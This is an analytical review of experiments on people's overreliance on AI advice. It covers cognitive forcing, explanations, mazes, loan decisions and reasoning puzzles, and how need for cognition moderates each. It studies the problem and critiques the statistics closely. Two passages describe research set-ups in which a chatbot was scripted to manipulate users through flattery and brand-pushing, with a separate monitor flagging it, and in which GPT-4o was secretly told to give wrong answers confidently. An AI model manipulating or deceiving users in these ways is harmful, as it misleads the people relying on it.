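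Leaving out part of an explanation could make someone think, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI recommends a path from S to T through A and B. The three stretches have lengths 4, 3 and 5, for a total of 12, but a path through C would be only 6 + 4 = 10. If the AI gives just the answer "12", the user has to solve the whole problem to check it. If it shows the entire path, the user can add up three numbers and look for a shorter path. If it shows only the stretch from S to A, the user has to work out the rest and may find the path through C while doing so.

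According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), participants relied on wrong answers less when they saw a partial explanation than when they saw none, and even less when they saw the complete solution.

This order of results makes it hard to credit forcing for the benefit. A partial explanation makes users think, but it also gives them information that users without an explanation don't have. If the benefit came from the extra thinking, partial explanations should have beaten full ones, which leave no gap to fill. They didn't, so the information probably accounts for much of the benefit. In the nutrition experiment, the people without forcing got a full explanation immediately, and compared with that kind of group, forcing did not help here.

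The choice of tasks probably matters. Users can check a complete path or a corrected sentence directly, and explanations that make checking easy can reduce overreliance without any forcing. A partial explanation may leave out the part that needs checking. In the example, the AI's path goes wrong at the first step, but if the mistake were somewhere between A and T, the partial explanation would not show it.

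### Need for cognition, or confidence?

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes the effects of NFC on cognitive forcing in these experiments as "similar" to those in the nutrition experiment, where high-NFC participants supposedly benefited most. Read literally, this claim is about whether NFC moderated the effect of forcing, not about who relied less on wrong answers overall.

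However, de Jong's summary doesn't include an interaction term or an effect size, so a resemblance to the 2021 result is only weak evidence of moderation. A difference in gains as small as the one in the nutrition data would also be hard to detect with these samples. If each participant saw only one type of explanation and the groups were equal in size, there were 88 people per group in the path experiment and 70 in the language experiment.

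De Jong reports another result that may be more useful to designers. Participants engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to reason through the problem alone, and otherwise relied on the AI. This would make forcing weakest on hard problems, for two reasons that multiply. Under the earlier formula for accuracy on wrong-advice trials, where *s* is how often people solve the problem themselves, lowering the rate of following by *d* raises accuracy (if everyone sees the advice) by

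gain = *d* × *s*

Suppose that on an easy problem, forcing reduces how often people follow the AI by 20 percentage points, and that people who rely on themselves are right 80 percent of the time. Accuracy then rises by 16 points. On a hard problem, people might engage so little that they follow the AI only 5 points less often, and those who stop following it might be right just 20 percent of the time. Accuracy then rises by only 1 point.

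Confidence could also produce a difference that looks like an effect of NFC. People who enjoy thinking tend to score somewhat higher on ability tests, as Frederick's correlations showed, and they may more often feel able to solve a problem. Forcing would then help them more even if their enjoyment of thinking made no difference. To separate the effect of confidence from that of NFC, an experiment would have to measure both people's confidence and their performance without AI.

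### Psychiatric risk and manipulative chatbots

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe an experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which Vejandla, Ray and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 373 participants. They report that the designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants low in NFC.

In their own experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not find that forcing helped either. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or pushing a brand. For some participants, a separate program, shown on screen as an animated dog, monitored the conversation. One group got a warning whenever the program detected manipulation. Another got the same warning and had to write a response. Two more groups got a briefing beforehand,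 one with forcing and one without, and a control group had no protection.

People in the control group followed 71.7 percent of the recommendations that the chatbot steered them towards. Plain warnings lowered this to 53.7 percent. Warnings that required a written response lowered it to 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from the control group (*p* = .147) or from plain warnings (*p* = .194). These results give designers no reason to require a written response, but with about 30 people in each group, they don't prove that the writing made the warnings less effective.

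A steered recommendation isn't necessarily wrong, so these figures don't strictly measure overreliance. The experiment is still relevant because it measures noticing a problem separately from resisting it. Participants who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more of the manipulative messages (*r* = .19), but they were not significantly less likely to go along with the chatbot (*r* = −.07). Neither correlation tests moderation. With a sample of 150, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second runs from about −.23 to .09, so there could be a small protective effect.

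### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing in a more realistic setting, using AI-written plans. AI systems often begin longer jobs by listing the steps they propose to follow. Someone who reads the plan carefully might catch a misunderstanding early, but people can accept a bad plan as uncritically as a bad answer.

In July and August 2025, the researchers recruited 214 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, an online recruitment platform for research. Each person reviewed plans and drafts for five writing jobs. OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced these in advance, so everyone saw the same text. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans, and the errors carried over into the drafts. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the plan for reorganising council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising news had irrelevant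 steps. The other two jobs, a library notice used as a warm-up and a persuasive essay, had no planted errors.

Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. What happened next depended on their group:

- Assumptions (45 people): they picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
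- What-if (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Both (59 people): they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- Control (60 people): they clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI, with a bonus for good feedback. The researchers compared the feedback with the planted errors and counted a response as overreliant if the person had accepted a plan or draft that contained an error. Someone who noticed the error but didn't write it down would therefore look overreliant. Even the control group had to rate the work twice and write a critique, which is more reflection than most software asks for, so the forcing questions may have had less to add.

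### A better question, or a more informative one?

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only the difference between these two groups was significant (*p* = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The assumptions question therefore did better than the what-if question, but in these comparisons neither question, nor the two combined, led to significantly less overreliance than a "Proceed" button. The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" sounds stronger than these results.

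The reported effect size, Cramér's *V* of .19, gives an idea of how large the difference was. For two groups of similar size and a yes-or-no outcome, it corresponds to a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. It also reveals how the researchers did the test. *V* is the square root of the test statistic divided by the number of observations, and the statistic was 10.25, so

*V* = √(10.25 / 285) = .19

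The 95 people in the two groups each judged three plans with errors, but the test treated the 285 judgements as if they came from 285 different people. Some people are more careful than others, so one person's three judgements tend to resemble each other and contain less information than judgements from three people. Correcting for this would raise the *p*-value from .008 to about .04 if the correlation between one person's judgements was .2, and to about .07 if it was .3.

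It is also unclear why the assumptions question did better. Ghosh and colleagues designed it to elicit argument analysis, or examining the premises behind a conclusion, and the what-if question to elicit hypothesis testing. They conclude that argument analysis is better suited to reviewing plans. But when they coded participants' descriptions of how the questions had affected their thinking, the assumptions group most often described hypothesis testing and the what-if group most often described argument analysis. The difference wasn't significant, but the descriptions don't support the idea that each question produced the intended kind of thinking.

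The questions also differed in how much information they gave. GPT-4o had written a separate assumptions question for each step, with answer options that stated the plan's assumptions, while the what-if question used a generic template. A participant could have spotted a flaw just by reading the options, much as someone could spot a bad path by looking at a full explanation. As with partial explanations, a design that required more thought also supplied more information, so it is hard to know whether the thought or the information made the difference.

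The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they used the designs, and the interviews give some reason to think the questions changed behaviour. Five of the 12 had concentrated on the draft rather than the plan, and the forcing questions led people to return to steps they hadn't examined. One participant realised that the AI had assumed it had information that was missing from the source material. Six interviewees preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. Two said they would rather have no forcing in everyday tools, because it interfered with how they worked and they already considered themselves critical of AI output. High-NFC participants in the nutrition experiment also liked forcing less, but two interviewees are too few to establish a pattern.

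### What the plan study measured about its users

Ghosh and colleagues improved on the 2021 design by giving participants the six-item NFC scale before the tasks and by using continuous scores in their statistical models. They also measured actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to consider evidence against one's own views, and asked participants about their familiarity with AI, their use of it and their trust in it.

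The models predict, among other things, whether a person judged a piece of work accurately, meaning that they caught a real error or correctly found none. In simplified form, the version that allows for moderation is

log-odds of an accurate judgement = constant + design + traits + task + (design × traits) + person

"Person" allows some people to be more accurate than others across all their tasks, so these models don't treat one person's repeated judgements as independent. The bracket contains the interaction terms, three for each trait because there are three forcing designs to compare with the control.

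The researchers tested the interactions by comparing how well the model fitted the data with and without the bracketed terms. For accuracy, the extra terms improved the fit by 11.04, on a scale where nine useless terms would improve it by 9 on average (*p* = .27). In a similar test of whether people changed their readiness rating after the forcing step, 15 extra terms improved the fit by 23.21 (*p* = .08). Neither result is significant, so the study provides no clear evidence that any of these traits changed how well forcing worked.

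The joint result is also weak evidence against moderation by NFC, because the test lumps several traits together and can miss one real interaction among several useless ones. If a single NFC term accounted for 7 of the 11.04 points, it would be clearly significant in a test of its own (*p* = .008), but the joint *p*-value would still be .27. If NFC were the only trait that mattered, a test of nine terms would need about 1.4 times as many participants as a test of the three NFC terms to have the same chance of detecting its effect. It is also not certain that NFC was in the accuracy test. The model's formula includes all five questionnaire measures, which would take 15 terms, but the test has only nine, enough for three measures.

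Whether NFC predicted accuracy is unclear too, because the model seems to contradict the raw data.

| | Rank in raw accuracy | Accuracy according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (best) | 33% |
| Both | 2 | 42% |
| Control | 3 | 52% |
| What-if | 4 (worst) | 58% |

The order is exactly reversed. In the model, people are also more accurate on tasks with planted errors, whereas in the raw data they were less accurate. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate judgements, in which case the percentages in the last column are error rates. Ghosh and colleagues describe the model's results as consistent with the raw ones, which makes sense only if this happened. In the model, NFC was weakly associated with accuracy (*p* = .07), but until the coding is clear, nobody can tell whether people who like thinking did better or worse. NFC did not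 significantly predict whether people changed their readiness ratings.

A swap wouldn't resolve every inconsistency. It would mean that the assumptions group made far fewer mistakes than the control group (33 percent compared with 52), a difference for which the paper reports a *p*-value of .002. Elsewhere, the paper reports .33 for the same comparison after correcting for testing several pairs, but such a correction should turn .002 into roughly .01. The model's estimates for the assumptions and what-if groups are also 25 points apart, while the raw test results imply a gap of at most about 13. The model can adjust for differences between people and tasks, so its estimates needn't match the raw results exactly, but these discrepancies make it unwise to rely on the model as evidence of a benefit that the simpler comparisons did not find.

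The groups may also have differed in NFC from the start. A test for such differences gave a statistic of 7.82, just above the 7.81 threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, which should produce nearly equal numbers, and they attribute the unequal final sizes to dropout. If at least 60 people started in each group, the assumptions group lost at least a quarter of its members.

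People who dislike thinking may be quicker to quit a task that keeps requiring it, so a forcing design could appear to reduce overreliance partly because its less motivated users had left. Dropout can't fully explain the results here, because the group with both questions had the most to do and kept 59 people. But the problem affects any study of NFC and forcing, and researchers could check for it by reporting the NFC scores of those who quit, since participants complete the questionnaire first.

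### Did low-NFC users gain less?

| | Participants | Effect of forcing overall | Low-NFC users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial explanations | 264 and 210 | Less overreliance than with no explanation, more than with a full one | Apparently gained less |
| Psychiatric risk | 373 | No reduction in bias | Apparently gained nothing |
| AI-written plans | 214 | No significant difference from the control group in overreliance | Measured, but no separate result |

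The psychiatric experiment's finding that forcing failed "particularly" among low-NFC participants is ambiguous. It could mean that forcing helped high-NFC participants a little and others not at all, or that it made low-NFC participants more biased. Either would widen the gap in bias between the groups if high-NFC participants were less biased to begin with. A designer would worry much more about the second, because some users would then be better off without the intervention.

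The nutrition, partial-explanation and psychiatric experiments all seem to favour high-NFC users, but their agreement is only weak evidence that NFC matters. If NFC made no difference, three independent studies would still all lean in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. Researchers are also more likely to mention a trait in a summary when it seemed to matter, so the studies people hear about will agree more than the full set does.

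The effect of forcing could also change over time. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and de Jong warns that users who repeatedly meet the same prompt may learn to answer it without thinking. If people who dislike thinking learn this sooner, forcing could help everyone equally at first but help them less than others after a few weeks. An hour-long experiment like the one on plans would be too short to show this difference.

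Ghosh and colleagues could learn more about the first hour from that experiment, though, because they already have the data for a direct test. They could fit the three NFC terms alone and report overreliance, with confidence intervals, under each design for people low and high in NFC.

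## Mazes and loan applications: explanations without forcing

Forcing steps add work, and people who dislike the work may skip or resent it. A designer could instead make wrong advice easier to catch, so that users need less motivation to catch it. This might help low-NFC users at least as much as anyone else. Two experiments, one with mazes and one with loan applications, measured NFC and let participants think as little as they liked.

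### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, borrow the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh the effort of a strategy against its benefits. On this view, people check the AI's advice when checking seems worth the effort, so overreliance is partly a choice and should change with the effort and benefits involved.

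The paper has no formula for this, but in a simple version people check when

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *B* is how much more a right answer is worth to them than a wrong one, and *C* is the effort of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five, four out of five checks change nothing, so *C* has to be small. A user can check by following the explanation or by solving the problem alone, and *C* is the cost of whichever is easier.

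An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if following it is much easier than solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations so often failed to reduce it in earlier experiments. In a nutrition task, for instance, judging the ingredients in the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as judging the meal. They suggest that cognitive forcing instead works by making it take more effort just to accept the advice.

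### Finding the way out of a maze

To vary the effort required, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes by saying which of four possible exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI, correct 80 percent of the time, suggested an exit. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could catch the mistake.

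Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The 340 participants, recruited on Prolific, practised with feedback and then worked without it. Half of them did 30 easy and medium mazes, six with wrong advice. Because hard mazes took longer, the other half did just 15, all hard, three with wrong advice.

| | Overreliance without highlighting minus with it (log-odds) | 95% credible interval |
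|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

(A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The paper doesn't name the unit, but other estimates in it are too large to be percentage points.)

In the hard mazes, highlighting clearly reduced overreliance. Someone who would follow wrong advice half the time without highlighting would follow it about 15 percent of the time with highlighting. For the other maze sizes, the intervals for the effect include zero.

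The account also implies that explanations help more as mazes get harder, but the evidence for that is weaker. Like the claim that forcing helps high-NFC people more, this is a claim about a difference between effects. Judging by the published intervals, the effect was about 1.6 larger in hard mazes than in easy ones, with a standard error of about 1.1. The difference may be larger in percentage points, because people already followed wrong advice much less on easy mazes, so highlighting had little room to help.

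Changing the explanation gave clearer support. Another 170 people got the route in words ("left, up, right" and so on), which they had to trace onto the maze themselves. They overrelied more than people with highlighting did on both medium and hard mazes, and about as much as people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the AI's route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed any wrong advice. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

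Mazes suit the account unusually well, though, because a route through a maze comes close to proving that the answer is right, which most AI explanations don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with the relevant words highlighted, but stopped two preregistered studies early because the effects looked small. They now think the long passages were too easy to skim. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that the account can explain some failures of explanations but doubts that it generalises. *WebXAII* (2025) reproduces the maze experiment's procedure in open-source software, which should make the experiment easier to repeat.

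### The prediction about need for cognition

Before collecting data, Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted that NFC would interact with highlighting in the hard mazes. They expected people who enjoy thinking to check the AI with or without a highlighted route, so highlighting would mainly help everyone else. They tested this moderation claim properly, with a continuous NFC score and an interaction term.

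The data did not support it. The estimated interaction was 0.35 per point of NFC on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.76 to 1.49. The paper doesn't say which group the model coded as 1, so readers can't tell which group a positive interaction would favour.

The interval is too wide to show that NFC made no difference. At one end, one point of NFC would change the effect of highlighting by 1.49, compared with an average effect of 1.74. With 170 people and three wrong-advice trials each, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction only if the true value was around 1.6, almost as large as the average benefit of highlighting.

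As in the nutrition experiment, participants answered the NFC items after the task. Doing huge mazes without a highlighted route may have lowered their NFC scores, which would distort any estimate of how NFC changes the effect of highlighting.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the hard mazes were so difficult that most people relied on the AI regardless of their NFC. But this can explain only part of the result. Even if nearly everyone without highlighting followed the AI, NFC could still have mattered among people with highlighting, who overrelied less often but still sometimes did. If it mattered only in that group, there would be an interaction between NFC and highlighting.

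They then looked at the medium mazes and did find one. The higher people's NFC, the less they gained from the highlighted route. This is the opposite of what Buçinca and colleagues concluded about forcing, and it would be good news for designers. But the analysis was exploratory, run after the planned one had failed, and the paper gives no figures for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves call their results on NFC "mixed".

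### Where the trait should matter

In the cost-benefit account, *C* should be lower for people high in NFC, because they enjoy thinking and so should find checking less of a burden, or even a small pleasure. This difference should matter most when checking is moderately hard, and little when it is so easy that everyone does it or so hard that nobody does.

The figures below are invented. They show how often two people would check the AI if the log-odds of checking were always 2 higher for the person with high need for cognition (NFC) than for the person with low NFC.

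| Cost of checking | High NFC | Low NFC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| Intermediate | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| High | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

An explanation moves people up the table by reducing the effort of checking, and who gains more depends on where they start and end. If the effort falls from high to intermediate, the high-NFC person checks 68 percentage points more often and the low-NFC person only 26. If it falls from intermediate to low, the low-NFC person gains 68 points and the high-NFC person 26. If it falls from high to low, both gain the same amount.

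The maze results fit this account easily. Highlighting may have moved hard mazes from the bottom row to the top, a shift in which the gain doesn't depend on NFC, and medium mazes from the middle row to the top, a shift in which low-NFC people gain more. But if high-NFC people had gained more on the medium mazes, the account would still fit if those mazes had moved from the bottom row to the middle. Unless researchers measure beforehand how much effort checking takes, the account is compatible with almost any result for NFC.

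In the invented figures, NFC shifts the log-odds of checking by the same amount in every row, so a regression on log-odds would show no interaction, even where one person gains 68 points and the other 26. The analysis of the maze data seems to have used log-odds, so it could have missed the pattern that the account implies, however many people took part.

Another of the maze experiments came close to measuring how much people wanted to avoid effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues let 76 people choose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer. The lower offer changed after each choice until the person was about equally willing to take either option. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, and about 17 more for highlighting on a medium maze than on an easy one. If NFC makes effort feel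 less burdensome, high-NFC people should have given up fewer credits for the easier option, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

### Loan applications

Cau and Spano tested NFC in a task where checking is much harder. Participants decided whether to approve loan applications, each described by eleven details about the applicant and the loan. The AI was a real model trained on a public data set, and it was right on about 83 percent of the test applications. To study overreliance, they deliberately included a larger share of mistakes in the experiment, so participants saw five applications with correct advice and three with wrong advice.

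The 288 participants filled in the six-item NFC scale before they started. They practised on eight other applications with feedback, and they earned a small bonus for each correct decision in the main round. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's decision, its confidence in that decision and its general accuracy. Four more groups also got an explanation, which was one of the following:

- three similar applications, with the AI's decisions on them
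- a chart of how much each detail counted for or against the decision
- an if-then rule that the application met
- three altered versions of the application that would have changed the AI's decision.

All of these describe how the AI reached its decision, and none contains an obvious error like a route through a wall. Participants with AI advice followed it on 77 percent of the applications where it was wrong and 69 percent of those where it was right, averaging over the published figures for each application. The applications the AI got wrong may have been the misleading ones, but people couldn't tell good advice from bad. They agreed with the AI far more often when its confidence was high.

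Cau and Spano predicted that, among the 192 people who saw explanations, the high-NFC half would be more accurate and find the task easier, but neither prediction held.

| High NFC compared with low NFC | Difference | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (log-odds) | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.17 to 0.23 |
| Rated difficulty (seven-point scale) | −0.08 | 0.12 | −0.32 to 0.16 |

(The intervals are calculated from the standard errors.)

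These estimates are fairly precise. For accuracy, the interval rules out a deficit of more than about 4 percentage points or an advantage of more than about 6. So unlike the maze result, this is evidence that NFC made little difference to how often people were right.

But it isn't evidence about overreliance, because accuracy here combines the trials with right and wrong advice. Suppose high-NFC people were more sceptical of the AI, and followed wrong advice 10 percentage points less often and right advice 6 points less often. Their gain on the three applications with wrong advice (3 × 10) would cancel their loss on the other five (5 × 6), and their overall accuracy would be the same as everyone else's.

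In their conclusion, Cau and Spano say that the NFC groups did not differ in reliance either, but they report no test of this. A test would have been worth running, because the study could have detected a gap of about 10 points, and the gap under the simple designs in the nutrition experiment was 27. With 192 people and three wrong-advice applications each, the difference between the two halves of the sample would have a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, or somewhat more if some people are more compliant than others.

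The loan study also provides little evidence about moderation. It compares NFC groups only among people who saw explanations, and it doesn't report whether any style of explanation helped one group more.

Both groups ranked the details of the application first among the things they thought they had used, the explanation second, and the AI's decision, confidence and accuracy last. Cau and Spano had expected low-NFC participants to rank the explanation last because it takes the most effort to read. However, the ranking doesn't measure how carefully anyone read it.

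Cau and Spano think NFC may stop predicting behaviour as tasks become more complex, which would put loan applications in the bottom row of the table. People may also have been willing to check but unable to. They had no expertise in lending and nothing in the explanation exposed an error, so thinking harder might not have helped much.

### Does the interface have to demand effort?

Before running their study, Cau and Spano had noticed that NFC seemed to matter mainly when an interface made people think or fetch the explanation themselves. They based this partly on two studies of music recommendations.

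For *To Explain or not to Explain* (2019), Millecamp, Htun and colleagues had 71 people make two playlists with a system that recommended songs from Spotify. In one version, users could click a "Why" button beside each song to see how it matched their stated preferences, while the other version had no explanations. Low-NFC users felt more confident about the playlist they made with explanations, but those with the highest NFC felt more confident without them. Some high-NFC users said they already knew why the system had picked a song, and one complained that the explanations showed the system's choices to be arbitrary.

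Millecamp and colleagues tested the interaction directly (χ² = 8.73, *p* = .003), which few studies in this field do. They report correcting for testing five traits against every outcome, but .003 is the uncorrected *p*-value for this statistic. Five traits and seven questionnaire measures make at least 35 tests, and correcting for all of them would make the result non-significant. The result also concerns confidence rather than overreliance, which was not possible in this task because a playlist has no wrong answer.

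According to Cau and Spano, the same group found no such effect of NFC in 2020, when the explanations were always visible. The group guessed that NFC makes more of a difference when people have to open the explanations. That is plausible, since opening one takes a little optional effort. But a significant result in one study and a null result in another could also mean that the significant result was a fluke.

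Cau and Spano also mention an exception. In a 2022 nutrition study by Gajos and Mamykina, people saw an explanation without a recommendation and then had to make their own decision. High-NFC participants learned more from this design than low-NFC ones. It had no added forcing step, but users still had to think for themselves because the AI gave them no answer to copy.

The 2021 nutrition experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea. Even under its simple designs, which required nothing of participants, those high in NFC followed wrong advice far more often than those low in NFC. *The Effect of Need for Cognition & Need for Affect*, a master's thesis by McGowan (2025) at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, likewise found that people higher in NFC reported relying on AI more, though it measured reliance in general and not reliance on wrong advice.

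## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

In the maze and loan experiments, the AI's advice usually appeared whether or not people wanted it, but chatbot users can choose whether to ask. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 participants that choice across three experiments and recorded when they asked and what they did with the answer. When the AI was wrong, people higher in NFC solved more puzzles. This is the best evidence so far that NFC predicts less overreliance, but it is less clear whether high-NFC people reject more bad answers or consult the AI less often.

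### Surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave add a "System 3" to dual-process theory for automated reasoning outside the brain, such as a chatbot's. They call adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, an older term for handing over a discrete part of a task, such as the arithmetic, while staying in charge of the reasoning.

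In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says that surrendering to an AI makes sense when it is right, as it often is. Shaw worries that someone who gets good code from a chatbot may start to trust it on subjects where it is much less reliable, such as mental health.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) borrows this distinction to explain why generative AI seems to have reduced what students retain in maths when calculators and search engines did not. On this view, a calculator leaves the reasoning to the student, while a chatbot can do all of it. This is an interpretation of a pattern in learning, not an observation of students accepting answers unchecked.

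Shaw and Nave observed people accepting answers but couldn't see how much thought went into it. They looked at cases where someone had asked the AI about a puzzle and received a wrong answer. They counted it as surrender if the person followed the answer, and as offloading if the person overrode it and solved the puzzle.

These labels describe the outcomes only loosely. Someone who checks the AI's answer, makes a mistake and agrees with it hasn't surrendered in the sense defined above. Someone who rejects the AI's answer and works out the right one hasn't offloaded much, so "correct override" is a safer name for that outcome.

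### Seven puzzles and an optional assistant

Participants tried to solve seven CRT problems, reworded so that people who knew the originals would have less of an advantage. Those with AI access had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each problem. They could use it as much as they liked, or not at all, before typing their own answer.

The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to respond to questions about the current puzzle with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, and a short explanation. It presented the wrong answer confidently, and it talked normally about anything else. A wrong-advice trial is therefore any trial on which the chatbot would have given the wrong answer if asked, even if nobody asked.

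After the puzzles, participants completed a five-item NFC scale, a three-item scale of trust in AI and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence.

Study 1 had 359 participants in a university laboratory, 121 of whom worked without AI. Study 2 had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Study 3 had 450, about half of whom could earn money for correct answers and received feedback after each answer. Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses in advance for all three studies.

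| | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed the AI, once they had opened it | | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Solved the puzzle | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People followed 80 percent of the wrong answers they saw and 93 percent of the right ones, so they were only somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad. They were more confident with AI than without it (77 compared with 65 on a 100-point scale), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the advice was wrong.

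### How much harm the wrong answers did

People consulted the AI on 52.8 percent of wrong-advice trials and followed it on 79.8 percent of those. Multiplying the two gives the share of all wrong-advice trials on which they adopted the AI's wrong answer:

0.528 × 0.798 = 0.42

Yet accuracy fell by only 14.3 points, from 45.8 to 31.5 percent. Many of the people who adopted the AI's wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, often with the same answer, because it was the one that comes to mind first. If the AI made no difference on the other trials, then without it people would have solved about a third (14.3 / 42.1) of the puzzles on which they adopted its mistake and got the other two thirds wrong.

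This also suggests that people tended to adopt wrong answers on puzzles they found difficult. Without AI, participants solved 46 percent of all puzzles, which is more than a third.

Access to the AI raised average accuracy from 46 to 51 percent, even though half of its answers were wrong, because right answers helped people more than wrong answers hurt them. Accuracy rose by 25 points on trials where the AI's advice was right. If people used the AI in the same way at any error rate, access would lower their average score only if more than about 64 percent of its answers were wrong.

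### Do high-NFC people ask less or reject more?

Study 1 linked all three traits to people's behaviour. The table gives odds ratios for a person one standard deviation higher on each trait, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A ratio below 1 means the behaviour was less likely.

| | Opened the chat | Followed a wrong answer, once they had opened it | Solved the puzzle on wrong-advice trials |
|---|---|---|---|
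| Need for cognition | 0.65 (0.45–0.93) | 0.74 (0.36–1.51) | 1.86 (1.26–2.75) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (0.48–1.02) | 0.23 (0.12–0.44) | 1.96 (1.33–2.88) |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (1.14–2.35) | 3.47 (1.79–6.73) | 0.36 (0.24–0.54) |

NFC and fluid intelligence had almost the same relationship with accuracy, but apparently for different reasons. More intelligent participants were much less likely to follow a wrong answer once they had seen it. High-NFC participants clearly opened the chat less, but they weren't reliably better at rejecting the wrong answers they saw there.

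Less asking alone could make a real difference. The odds of consulting on a wrong-advice trial were 0.528 / 0.472, or 1.12. For someone one standard deviation higher in NFC, they would be

1.12 × 0.65 = 0.73

which corresponds to consulting on 42 percent of trials (0.73 / 1.73). If that person follows 79.8 percent of wrong answers, like everyone else, they adopt the AI's mistake on about 34 percent of wrong-advice trials instead of 42 percent. The next table adds possible differences in following, taken from the estimate in Study 1 and the two ends of its interval.

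| | Consults | Follows | Adopts the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 53% | 80% | 42% |
| Higher NFC, consults less | 42% | 80% | 34% |
| Also follows less (ratio 0.74) | 42% | 75% | 31% |
| Also follows much less (0.36) | 42% | 59% | 25% |
| But follows more (1.51) | 42% | 86% | 36% |

These figures are only illustrative. The ratio of 0.65 is uncertain, and its interval would put the second row anywhere from 27 to 41 percent. The ratio also comes from a model that allows for unmeasured differences between people, and applying such a ratio to a group average tends to exaggerate the effect. The extra questions that low-NFC people ask may not be typical either. If they ask about puzzles they could have solved themselves, they may be better able to spot a wrong answer.

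By the same calculation, asking less would also lead a high-NFC person to adopt right answers on about 40 percent of the trials where the AI's advice was right, instead of 50 percent. They would resemble Ben, the invented user who adopted few wrong answers only because he seldom looked at the AI's advice.

Asking the AI less often cannot explain most of the difference in accuracy, though. A ratio of 1.86 would raise accuracy on wrong-advice trials from 31.5 percent to about 46 percent, a gain of nearly 15 percentage points. Adopting the wrong answer 8 percentage points less often would account for at most about 4 points of that gain, because people who avoid the AI's mistake still have to solve the puzzle. The rest must come from solving more puzzles without the AI's help or from rejecting more of its wrong answers.

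### The other studies and the pooled analysis

Study 2 had about twice as many people with AI access, and again found no reliable link between NFC and following the chatbot's advice (odds ratio about 0.84, interval 0.65 to 1.08). However, this analysis seems to combine right and wrong advice. A discerning user would follow right answers more and wrong ones less, and the two effects could cancel out.

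The evidence linking NFC to asking the chatbot was also weaker than in Study 1. NFC did not significantly predict who used the chat regularly (*p* = .10). People who opened the chat at least twice scored lower on NFC than the rest (3.36 vs. 3.57), but the *t* of −6.18 that Shaw and Nave report greatly overstates the evidence for this difference. Their test has over 2,400 degrees of freedom, which is impossible with 485 people unless it counts each person once per puzzle. Each person's NFC score is the same for every puzzle, so the repeats add no information. Dividing *t* by √7 to correct for them gives about −2.3, which is still significant (*p* ≈ .02).

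Shaw and Nave then combined all the trials, including those of 81 people who had done Study 1 online. When people asked the AI and got a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2 percent of the time, correctly overrode it 19.7 percent, and overrode it with another wrong answer 7.1 percent. Here NFC did make a difference, as the odds of following the AI's wrong answer rather than correctly overriding it were less than half as large for someone one standard deviation higher in NFC (ratio 0.46, interval 0.33 to 0.64).

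Leaving out the failed overrides, the average participant followed 79 percent of these wrong answers. A ratio of 0.46 would put someone one standard deviation above average in NFC at 63 percent and someone one standard deviation below at 89 percent. (As before, this probably overstates the gap.)

This result doesn't contradict Study 1. The ratio of 0.46 lies inside Study 1's interval for following (0.36 to 1.51). Study 1 could easily have missed an effect of this size, because it had 238 people with AI access and they opened the chat about half the time.

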